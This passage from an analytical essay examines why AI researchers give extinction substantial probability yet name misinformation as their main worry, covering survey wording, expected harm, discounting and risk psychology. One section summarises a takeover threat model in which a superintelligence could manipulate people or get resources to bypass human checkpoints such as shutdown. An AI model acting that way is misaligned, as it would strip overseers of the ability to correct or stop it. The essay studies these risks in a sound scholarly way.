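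The difference is larger between two questions that the same respondents answered. In one, they divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes and gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9 percent. In the other, about extinction, the mean was 14.4 to 19.4 percent, depending on the version. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because respondents had to assume for that question that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment.

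The most likely explanation is that respondents gave extinction less probability when they also had to leave room for four other futures. People who judge one event by itself aren't reminded of the alternatives, so the extinction question might exaggerate the mean by half or more. The median changed much less. It was 5 percent for the divided question and for two of the three extinction versions, so most of the difference in means comes from people who gave high numbers.

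Asking researchers whether they agree with a statement, instead of asking for a probability, can also change how worried they seem. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. A year later, more than half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to something worse. Part of the difference may come from the different populations surveyed and the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. But the wording may also matter, because a researcher who gives an event a 5 percent chance might still call it "not plausible", and so seem worried in one survey and unconcerned in the other.

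The wording of near-term harms matters just as much. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47 percent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about a future in which near-full automation "leaves most people economically powerless". In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of American voters the same year, 68 percent expressed concern about mass unemployment. Grace and colleagues suggest that the severity of the scenarios partly explains such differences, since people consider extreme ones less likely. A researcher who fears ordinary job losses might give AI Impacts' much more drastic scenario a low rating.

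The misinformation scenario in AI Impacts' survey was mild. It involved only AI making it easy to spread false information, which was already true in 2023. For the scenario about badly set goals, respondents had to imagine a catastrophe, such as an AI system developing and using powerful weapons. The ranking might have been different if the survey had paired this with an equally drastic scenario about false information, such as the collapse of democratic elections.

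### The order of the questions

Once a survey has mentioned extinction, respondents may have it in mind during later questions, and they may try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. In the AI Impacts survey, everyone had seen extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome before they reached the extinction question at the end. This could have raised the probabilities they gave there by making extinction seem normal to consider, or kept those probabilities close to the figure they had entered earlier.

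AI Impacts had a random half of respondents rate the eleven scenarios before it first mentioned extinction, so only that half had already considered everyday dangers. If thinking about such dangers changes the probability people give to extinction, the two halves should give different probabilities, and anyone can check this in the public data. The comparison can't show whether giving a probability of extinction first changes what people say worries them.

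The reverse order, with the extinction question first, matters more for the puzzle. A researcher who has just entered a 10 percent chance of extinction might feel foolish writing "fake news" as their greatest worry about AI a minute later. If many changed their answer for that reason, the 3 percent in the UCL survey would be partly due to nobody having mentioned extinction beforehand. If most still wrote "fake news", that would be strong evidence that they hold both views and see no conflict between them.

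### What wording leaves unexplained

The form of the questions can explain why the UCL figure for existential risk is only 3 percent. When respondents can give only one answer, almost every concern gets a few percent, including some that most researchers share. It is misleading to compare the 3 percent with the 51 percent who gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance in 2024 and treat the whole gap as a contradiction.

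Misinformation comes well ahead of existential risk both in UCL's open answers and when AI Impacts supplies a list, so the open format doesn't explain the gap. In 2024, about half as many AI Impacts respondents had serious concern about an AI-caused disaster as about false information. In UCL's answers, existential risk appeared about two-fifths as often as misinformation. But UCL's respondents mentioned worries about advanced AI, taken together, about as often as false or low-quality information. So the open question doesn't appear to make people leave out fears about advanced AI more than other fears. The misinformation scenario in the AI Impacts list is mild, which may account for some of its lead there, but that wouldn't explain the lead in UCL's survey, where respondents chose their own words.

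I am less sure that the typical researcher would stand by 5 or 10 percent. Changes of wording within the AI Impacts survey change the figure by a factor of about two. The "1 in X" experiment suggests that a different format could change it much more, at least among people with no expertise in AI. I expect a smaller effect among researchers, given the superforecasters' answers, but that is a guess, because the experiment didn't include them.

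Comparing separate surveys can't show how much the way a question is asked affects the answers, because the surveys differ in other ways too. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered AI Impacts' general extinction question with a few added words and chose from ranges instead of entering a number. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the self-selected audience, the added words, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress as possible reasons for the difference, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

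A split-sample experiment would avoid this problem by randomly dividing one pool of AI researchers into three groups and changing one thing at a time. The first group would write down their main worry and then give a probability of extinction. The second would answer the same questions in reverse order, and the third would choose their main worry from a list that includes extinction. If researchers leave extinction out because they don't think of it, the second and third groups should name it far more often than the first.

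The same experiment could test how the answer format affects the probabilities people give. Some respondents would enter a percentage, some would answer in the form "1 in X", and some would use "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. Everyone would give one probability for extinction and another for permanent disempowerment. At the end, respondents would see their answers side by side and could revise them.

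The experiment would need about 750 people in each group to have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 6 percent in the share who name extinction. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had enough respondents for three such groups. Testing the number formats would take fewer people if the effect were anywhere near as large among researchers as among college graduates, because even a hundredfold difference would be obvious in a few dozen answers.

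## Can it be reasonable to think extinction quite likely and still worry more about something else?

A researcher might give extinction a 10 percent chance, stick to that figure however the question is worded, and still name misinformation as her main worry. Psychology may explain how she came to hold both views, but that wouldn't show whether she has good reasons for them.

### Expected harm

The standard way to compare an unlikely disaster with a common problem is by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100, so by this measure it is worse than a certain loss of $50. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their efforts accordingly.

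About eight billion people are alive today, so a 10 percent chance of extinction comes to 800 million expected deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Neither figure includes the generations who would never be born.

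If only 2 of the researcher's 10 percentage points are for extinction and the other 8 are for permanent disempowerment, the expected deaths fall to 160 million. She would also have to count whatever harm she sees in people losing control of their future.

To be as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction, misinformation would have to harm the average person as much as a one-in-ten chance of being killed. Someone could believe it does, perhaps because false information might start a nuclear war, but most people who worry about deepfakes probably don't.

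However, people can reasonably rank their worries by more than expected harm. They may also consider how soon a harm will come, how certain it is, whether they can do anything about it, and whether it is their responsibility.

### How much difference timing makes

Suppose the researcher spreads her 10 percent evenly over the next hundred years.

| Period | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
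|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 40 million |
| 30 years | 3% | 240 million |
| 100 years | 10% | 800 million |

Over thirty years, the period that AI Impacts used for its concern ratings, the expected deaths come to about a quarter of a billion, even though a half-percent chance of extinction over five years sounds like something she could leave for later.

Even over five years, misinformation doesn't come close to extinction in expected deaths. The experts in the Delphi study gave false information a 12.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million, the expected deaths would be 128,000, compared with 40 million from extinction. A false-information catastrophe would have to kill more than 300 million people on average to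 match that. This comparison is crude, because huge financial losses or the collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic, but the gap is so large that timing alone can't justify ranking misinformation first.

The researcher might not spread her 10 percent evenly over time, though. If she expects machines to overtake people in the 2040s, she may put almost none of it in the next five years. Misinformation could then be the greater danger over that period. But she would need a reason to worry only about the next five years, and UCL's question set no such limit.

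The timing argument doesn't work for people who expect the danger soon. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers only the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. If the risk is spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 5 percent over five years, or 400 million expected deaths. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called the 10 percent figure "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

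### If AI progress is slow, or rapid

How soon the danger arrives depends partly on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a May and June 2026 survey for two scenarios. AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in the slow-progress scenario, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years.

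| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The catastrophe is about twelve times as likely by 2030 with rapid progress as with slow progress, and five times as likely by 2100. With rapid progress, half of the century's risk falls before 2050, so spreading the risk evenly would make the next few decades look safer than these experts think they are.

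Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. A 0.08 percent chance of it means at least 640,000 expected deaths by 2030, only five times the rough figure for misinformation. Both numbers are minimums, and modest changes to the assumptions could reverse their order. Someone who expects slow progress and cares only about the next few years could reasonably put misinformation first. With rapid progress, the minimum is eight million expected deaths by 2030, which makes that ranking much harder to defend.

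The experts thought smaller harms were more likely. Their median estimate was a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Some harms are already happening. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow or $70 billion if it is rapid.

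Expected harm already takes certainty into account, since a likely harm gets more weight than an unlikely one of the same size. A person who then worries more about a harm because it is almost certain is counting its certainty twice. Being cautious usually means giving extra weight to the unlikely disaster, which is why people buy fire insurance.

### Doubting one's own number

The researcher may not trust small probabilities enough to multiply them by eight billion lives. In his *Essai d'arithmétique morale* (1777), the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and gives it no thought.

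Philosophers still debate such limits, because without them, expected value can lead to absurd decisions. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward later. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money.

Ten percent is a thousand times Buffon's limit, and even 0.1 percent a year is ten times it. To ignore extinction on these grounds, the researcher would have to believe the true probability is far lower than the one she gave.

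She might well believe that. Hinton also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, in the newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. But doubting an estimate isn't a reason to replace it with zero. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, her overall probability is the average, about 5 percent. If instead she is 95 percent sure that the right figure is 0.01 percent and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is 10 percent, her overall probability is about 0.5 percent, or 40 million expected deaths.

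She should account for her doubts by lowering the 10 percent, if she hasn't already, and not subtract them again when she ranks her worries. Since her expertise is in AI rather than forecasting, she could reasonably move towards the superforecasters' estimates. But even their median estimate, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100, comes to 30 million expected deaths.

### Leaving it to others, or giving up

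People don't usually worry much about a danger they trust someone else to deal with. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse what they call the checkpoints argument, which holds that humanity will have several chances to stop a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every mental task, before it can do fatal harm. People could decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The superintelligence would also depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the economy was fully automated.

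Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before a superintelligence exists. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a system better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get resources without human help or manipulate people into cooperating.

The argument also risks counting the same thing twice. If the researcher expects people to intervene successfully in most cases, her 10 percent estimate should already reflect that. The argument gives her a reason to worry less only if her estimate assumes that nobody takes new precautions. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify whether to assume this.

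The Delphi study asked experts to estimate risks with and without practical precautions. With precautions, the number of risks given at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 fell from 18 to five, but all 24 were still above 5 percent. The experts evidently expect precautions to help, but not enough for other people to stop worrying.

Even so, the researcher may reasonably think that extinction is mainly someone else's responsibility. According to the Delphi study, a person's responsibility for a risk depends on whether they can address it, whether they ought to, and whether the harm will happen if they don't act. The experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A university researcher who builds software for reading X-rays has little influence over whether a company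 trains a superintelligence, but she can correct bias in her own data and is partly to blame if that bias harms patients.

If she is ranking the problems she should deal with herself, she can put bias first and still think extinction would be far worse. This is the strongest of the reasons considered here, because she doesn't have to change her 10 percent estimate or think extinction less terrible. It applies less well to misinformation, because most AI researchers can do little more about it than about extinction.

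It also depends on the people responsible doing their job. Peter Slattery, who co-led the Delphi study, said in the MIT Sloan press release that competition gives AI companies and governments limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A researcher who believes them has less reason to leave the problem to others.

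The opposite belief, that nobody can do anything about extinction, could also justify focusing on something else, but only if it is true almost without exception. Even an action that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 80 lives in expectation. Someone who accepts Buffon's limit can ignore such a tiny change, but then her reason is that her own influence is negligible, and the danger is still just as large.

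People can also act on a danger without making it their main worry. Gowers writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. He still agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because he doesn't know how worried he should be and the stakes are so high.

### People harmed now

Some critics of the focus on extinction argue that people already suffering because of AI should come first. For example, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch has called for attention to known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy, instead of speculative future ones.

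One version of this argument is that talk of extinction distracts from those problems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They note that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that public interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since money spent on removing bias from data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024.

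Even if there is no distraction, the researcher might think that present victims have a stronger moral claim. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers one way to defend this. Scanlon argues that people should judge a moral principle by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, not by adding up the harms to everyone. On this view, the number of people who might die doesn't automatically outweigh the claim of one person who is suffering now.

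But extinction would kill every individual, and no one could have a more serious complaint than being killed. Someone who loses a job to AI also has a strong complaint, but few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of being killed to keep a job. Even a 3 percent chance of death over thirty years is a grave risk to impose on someone. Extinction would also kill the people whom AI is harming now.

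To put present harms first, the researcher would therefore have to believe that a harm someone is already suffering matters much more than a risk of something worse happening to everyone, including that person. This is plausible for the gravest present harms, such as wrongful imprisonment caused by faulty software, but much less so for most misinformation.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually give future costs less weight than present ones, partly because money can earn interest and partly because people may be richer later. Neither reason clearly applies to deaths. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less merely because they come later.

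The researcher might disagree with Ramsey and discount future deaths, but this makes less difference than she might think. Spread over a hundred years, her 10 percent chance of extinction comes to eight million expected deaths a year. Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces the total from 800 million to about 250 million. At 10 percent a year, a far higher rate than most people would consider reasonable for human lives, the total is still 80 million.

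Discounting reduces the weight given to people who would be born centuries from now much more. If someone worries about extinction mainly because of those generations, a high discount rate could remove most of that concern. But the 800 million expected deaths don't include those generations.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics might say that a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance but doesn't rank it first is either inconsistent or insincere. Risk managers would probably agree that it should rank first. Under many of their frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. AI researchers' estimates usually cover a longer period, but extinction is also thousands of times worse than the million deaths that counted as a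 catastrophe in the Delphi study.

Ramsey argued in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the strength of a belief is roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, which gives the charge of insincerity a philosophical basis. By that standard, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent but does nothing differently believes this less strongly than she claims. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the public. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53 percent of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet most people carry on as usual.

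This is a serious challenge to survey answers, because respondents give up nothing by entering a percentage. It is weaker against people who have given something up for their beliefs, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Big Technology also considers such warnings sincere, since a pause in AI development would cost the companies a lot of money.

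NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives three reasons why people who believe in the danger might still build advanced AI. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, that they can't make dangerous AI safe without building it, or that someone less responsible would otherwise build it first. These reasons could answer the charge of insincerity, but they don't help explain why a researcher would put misinformation first, because people who accept them can still rank extinction as the greatest danger.

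Ramsey's standard also concerns action, and people can act without worrying. Most of AI Impacts' respondents support more AI safety research. A researcher who does, and who would vote for stricter rules on advanced AI, is acting to some extent on her belief about extinction, even if she worries most about deepfakes.

The researcher contradicts her own 10 percent estimate if she means that misinformation is the greatest danger from AI, unless she is thinking only of the next few years or expects misinformation to do extraordinary harm. But she can consistently put misinformation first if she means it is the problem she is best placed to do something about. UCL's open question allows either meaning, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which researchers are inconsistent.

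## What does psychology say about the difference between judging a risk and worrying about it?

A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance and worries more about misinformation may never have compared the two. Psychologists have found that people's worry often doesn't match their own estimates of risk, and have proposed several explanations. Almost all their evidence comes from students, patients and members of the public thinking about hazards such as floods, nuclear waste and electric shocks.

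### How closely worry follows judged risk

In *Worry and Risk Perception*, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (1998) compared people's ratings of risks with their ratings of worry. The two were only weakly correlated, even for the same hazard. Sjöberg explains that rating a risk is a more intellectual task, while worry is an emotional reaction. He also found that risk and worry were related differently in different groups of people, so an overall correlation may describe some people badly. In health research, the correlation between judged risk and worry is typically about 0.3, so one accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the other.

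Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about various risks. They found, however, that worry depended largely on how probable people thought the risks were, and that people who worried more wanted more action.

Both findings can be true. Baron and colleagues were explaining why some people want more done about risks in general than others do. People who consider every danger likely may also worry about all of them, which would link worry to probability when we compare people. But each person might still not worry most about the danger they consider most likely or most harmful, and the puzzle about AI researchers is about how each person ranks the dangers.

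People's answers to open questions about worry can have little to do with local conditions. In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, an article about a five-country European study, Sjöberg (1996) reports that unemployment was a key risk when people described their worries, even in Norway, where unemployment was quite low.

### Fear and probability

*Risk as Feelings*, a review article by Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), gives the best-known explanation, which is that people respond to a risk in two ways at once. They assess it, mainly by its probability and severity, and they have an immediate feeling about it, such as fear or dread. The feeling depends partly on things that hardly affect the assessment, including how vividly a person can picture the outcome and how soon it might come. When the two conflict, the feeling often determines what people do.

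In the most direct experiments, volunteers waited for an electric shock after learning how strong and how likely it would be. Those who expected stronger shocks showed more arousal, measured by heart rate and sweating, but the probability of a shock made almost no difference unless it was zero.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found something similar when they asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. Loewenstein and colleagues give these figures:

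| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If worry about extinction works like fear of a shock, a researcher who puts the chance at 25 percent needn't worry much more than one who puts it at 1 percent. But even a small chance of something frightening can cause a lot of worry. People would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock as to avoid a 1 percent chance of the loss. If extinction works the same way, a 10 percent chance of it should worry researchers a great deal.

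This explanation therefore works only if most researchers don't form a frightening picture of extinction. That is plausible. In an insurance experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than from "all possible causes", although the second policy also covers terrorism. Like "all possible causes", "human extinction from AI" covers many possible events without bringing any particular one to mind. A faked video of a politician is much easier to picture, because most researchers have seen one. However, none of these experiments measured how vividly AI researchers imagine either danger.

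People can also understand a risk without fearing it. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, went back to these decks sooner after a loss than other players. They often went bankrupt, though they understood the game and wanted to win. The other players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients didn't. One interpretation is that the patients knew the danger but couldn't feel it. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that such damage may have other effects. Studying people with brain injuries also can't show how often healthy people know a danger without feeling it.

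The review also includes a new study, in which 115 students imagined finding out that their taxi driver was drunk. They could stay in the taxi or walk five miles. On a scale from 0 to 5, students rated their own worry at 3.71 on average and a typical student's at 3.16. They also thought themselves more likely than a typical student to get out. The two differences were correlated at 0.58. This fits the idea that worry moves people to act, although a correlation between imagined feelings and imagined choices can't show that one causes the other.

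UCL asked about worry, rather than the fear people feel just before a shock. Fear is usually brief and intense, while worry is milder and can return for years. There is less evidence on worry, but it suggests the same conclusion. Elke Weber and Hsee asked people to price risky investments and to rate how worried they would be while waiting for the outcome. The probability of a loss affected the worry ratings much less than the prices.

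### What comes to mind

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, students listened to a recording of the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 students who then judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other students tried to recall the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

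The same thing can happen with real dangers. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues in which people thought that homicide killed more people than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people hear about murders more often.

Examples of misinformation are everywhere and AI has never caused extinction, but this difference doesn't seem to explain why AI researchers name only misinformation as a worry. Tversky and Kahneman measured judgments of frequency and probability, not worry. They suggest that people judge a unique event by trying to imagine how it could happen, and consider it very unlikely if they can't think of a plausible way. A researcher who can't imagine how AI would cause extinction should therefore give it a tiny probability as well as leaving it out of her worries, yet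 the typical researcher gives it 5 or 10 percent.

Availability could help explain why experts' extinction estimates are so high. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking a lot about an extreme outcome may make it seem more likely, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war can temporarily have this effect. However, AI researchers' mean estimate hardly moved when warnings about AI became prominent in 2023, which is some evidence against this explanation.

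Salience could also affect worry directly, without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* calls it a third major influence on perceived risk, alongside probability and severity. Perceived risk can change as public attention to a problem rises and falls, even if the danger's probability and severity stay the same. This direct effect fits the experts' answers better, because a researcher could keep her estimate of extinction risk at 10 percent for years while her main worry changed with the news.

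UCL's survey was open during the British general election of July 2024 and the American presidential campaign. Concern about fake political videos may have helped make misinformation the third most common worry, but this is a guess because the team asked the question only once.

### Dangers that seem far away

"Psychological distance" is psychologists' term for how remote an event feels. An event can feel remote because it is far off in time or space, unlikely, or likely to affect other people. Experiments show that distance in time, at least, affects fear. In 1971, Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Those who expected to wait 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than the other two groups.

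Ned Welch, a co-author of *Risk as Feelings*, tested a longer delay. He offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week, and 9 agreed while 49 declined. When the day came, he let everyone reconsider. Six of the 9 volunteers backed out, and none of the 49 chose to tell a joke. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear had grown as the moment approached. Nothing else about the task had changed, but there were only 9 volunteers.

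Many researchers are thinking in decades, which is much longer than a week. If fear also grows over that longer period as a danger approaches, researchers may give extinction a substantial probability now but start to worry only when it seems close.

Physical distance doesn't always reduce worry. Sjöberg reports that in the European study, Spaniards rated the risk from nuclear power in eastern Europe as high as Swedes did, even though Spain is much farther away.

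The UCL results are consistent with the idea that people worry less about risks that seem further off in time, but they can't confirm it. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to mention existential risk or alignment than those who didn't. This may be because the danger felt closer to them, but they may also have thought it more probable.

### Eight billion deaths

People's feelings also respond weakly to the number of victims. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds a year were dying, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. To explain such results, Daniel Kahneman and others suggest that people picture a single bird soaked in oil, and that this picture determines their answer more than the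 number does. Critics objected that the survey described even the largest number as only about 2 percent of the birds, so respondents may have considered all three losses small.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public and students to compare a future without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. Most people thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent was worse than the step from 80 to 100 percent, apparently because they concentrated on the immediate deaths and suffering. More people considered extinction uniquely bad when the questions drew attention to the long-term future.

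If AI researchers react similarly, eight billion deaths won't feel thousands of times worse to them than a million. This insensitivity to numbers could make extinction feel no worse than a much smaller disaster, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they worry most about misinformation, which usually kills nobody.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Weber, another co-author of *Risk as Feelings*, helped develop the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can worry only so much at a time. As they worry more about one danger, they should worry less about others. Early support came from farmers in Argentina, whose concern about the climate fell as their concern about politics rose. If the hypothesis is right, AI researchers who worry a lot about jobs and deepfakes may have little worry left for extinction.

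The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether a new worry displaces old ones, because it gave almost everyone a large one. For *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021), Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

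Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues separated worry from attention in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). They found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change, but did not find that people worried less about climate change as they worried more about COVID-19. The distinction matters for the UCL survey because someone who writes down a single worry may be reporting whatever has her attention, and attention seems to be limited.

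The idea of a fixed amount of worry also fits badly with Sjöberg's observation that some people worry about virtually every risk and others about almost none. AI researchers seem able to have many serious concerns at once, judging by their ratings in the AI Impacts surveys.

### Pressure among colleagues

Researchers might also have worries they are reluctant to express. There is some evidence of such caution in climate science. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues found that major scientific assessments had underestimated several effects of warming. They suggest that professional values such as restraint make scientists wary of dramatic claims.

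If AI researchers avoid naming extinction for fear of looking silly, the same caution should lower the probabilities they give, as it apparently lowered the climate projections. It could explain the gap between the odds they give and the worries they name only if entering 10 percent feels less dramatic than writing "extinction". In some groups, researchers may instead feel pressure to mention catastrophe, since an AI safety researcher who never does might seem out of place.

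Identifying with their field could instead lead experts to judge its risks as smaller. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) describes surveys in which nuclear experts considered nuclear power much less risky than the public did, but rated the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food experts also rated some risks lower than the public did, but not those outside their responsibility. The experts may have given lower ratings in their own field because they were defending their work, or because they knew more about the precautions taken there.

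AI researchers don't fit this pattern neatly, because many of them give substantial odds to a catastrophe from their own technology. Identification might still influence which danger they name. In malicious use and misuse, UCL's two most common categories, much of the blame falls on users, while a system that escapes human control reflects badly on its makers. But respondents also named bias and hype, which reflect badly on the field too. Karanam also found that university and industry researchers named existential risk about equally often, which counts against this explanation because people whose employers sell AI should have more reason to avoid the subject.

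What researchers hear from colleagues may also influence what they worry about, though this is only conjecture. Those who work on language models probably hear more about false text, and those who work on computer vision probably hear more about surveillance and faked images. UCL sampled papers from both fields, so comparing their authors' answers would be a simple first test.

### Telling the explanations apart

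None of the experiments described here involved AI researchers. Surveys of those researchers offer some clues, such as extinction estimates that held steady between 2022 and 2023. The proposed mechanisms make different predictions, but the surveys weren't designed to distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Source of the evidence | Prediction for AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Worry responds weakly to probability | Volunteers in experiments | Those who give extinction 25% worry little more than those who give it 1% |
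| Salience | Students and the public | Worry about advanced AI rises after prominent incidents and fades with the news |
| Distance in time | Volunteers and students | Among people who give the same odds, those who expect advanced AI sooner worry more |
| Insensitivity to the number of victims | The public | A scenario with eight billion deaths causes little more worry than one with a million |
| Finite pool of worry | Farmers, though tests during the pandemic went against it | Those who become more worried about misinformation become less worried about an AI disaster |
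| Reluctance to sound alarmist | Climate assessments | More people name extinction when nobody can trace the answer to them |
| Identification with the field | Nuclear and food experts | Researchers play down dangers from their own kind of system, but not from other technologies |

The public AI Impacts data could already show whether people who give extinction higher odds also rate an AI disaster as a greater concern, and whether that relationship depends on how soon they expect advanced AI. A concern rating isn't a direct measure of worry, so a new survey should ask about both concern and worry. The finite pool hypothesis is harder to test this way, because some people worry about everything, which would hide any tendency for one worry to crowd out another. Testing it would take at least two surveys of the same people.

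If salience largely determines which worries people name, the Hugging Face attack and the researchers' open letter in the summer of 2026 should make researchers more likely to name extinction or loss of control than they were in 2024. UCL could test this by putting the same question to a new sample chosen in the same way.

An increase wouldn't prove that salience was the cause. Researchers may have raised their estimates because they learned from the incidents that AI systems are harder to control than they had thought. They may also feel the danger is closer, or be more willing to mention it now that so many colleagues have done so publicly.

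A new survey should therefore ask researchers for a probability and an expected date as well as what worries them. If worry has increased but the other two answers haven't changed, the more likely cause is salience or a change in what researchers feel able to say. A follow-up a year later could help separate the two, provided no major new incidents occurred in between. Worry that came from the news should fade as the coverage does, but researchers who had been keeping quiet would have little reason to stop naming extinction.

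## Are misuse, misinformation and job loss separate from extinction risk?

For some researchers, extinction and their main worry may be the same concern. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills most of humanity could give extinction a 10 percent chance in the AI Impacts survey and write "misuse" in the UCL survey. The general version of the extinction question allows this because it isn't limited to a particular cause. Her two answers would describe the same danger, so they wouldn't need the psychological explanations, which depend on the two concerns being separate.

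### What "misuse" can mean

The UCL categories barely distinguish a student who cheats on an essay from a terrorist who engineers a pandemic. In the table that Karanam published, "malicious use" covers harm "by members of the public or criminals", which seems to leave out governments and companies. Yet the sample answer for that category blames "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations".

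The person who wrote that answer, the same one who explicitly ruled out rogue AI, was unusually clear that their worry was people using much less capable AI to benefit themselves at others' expense. They said this often happens in "very insipid ways", which doesn't seem to describe mass killing.

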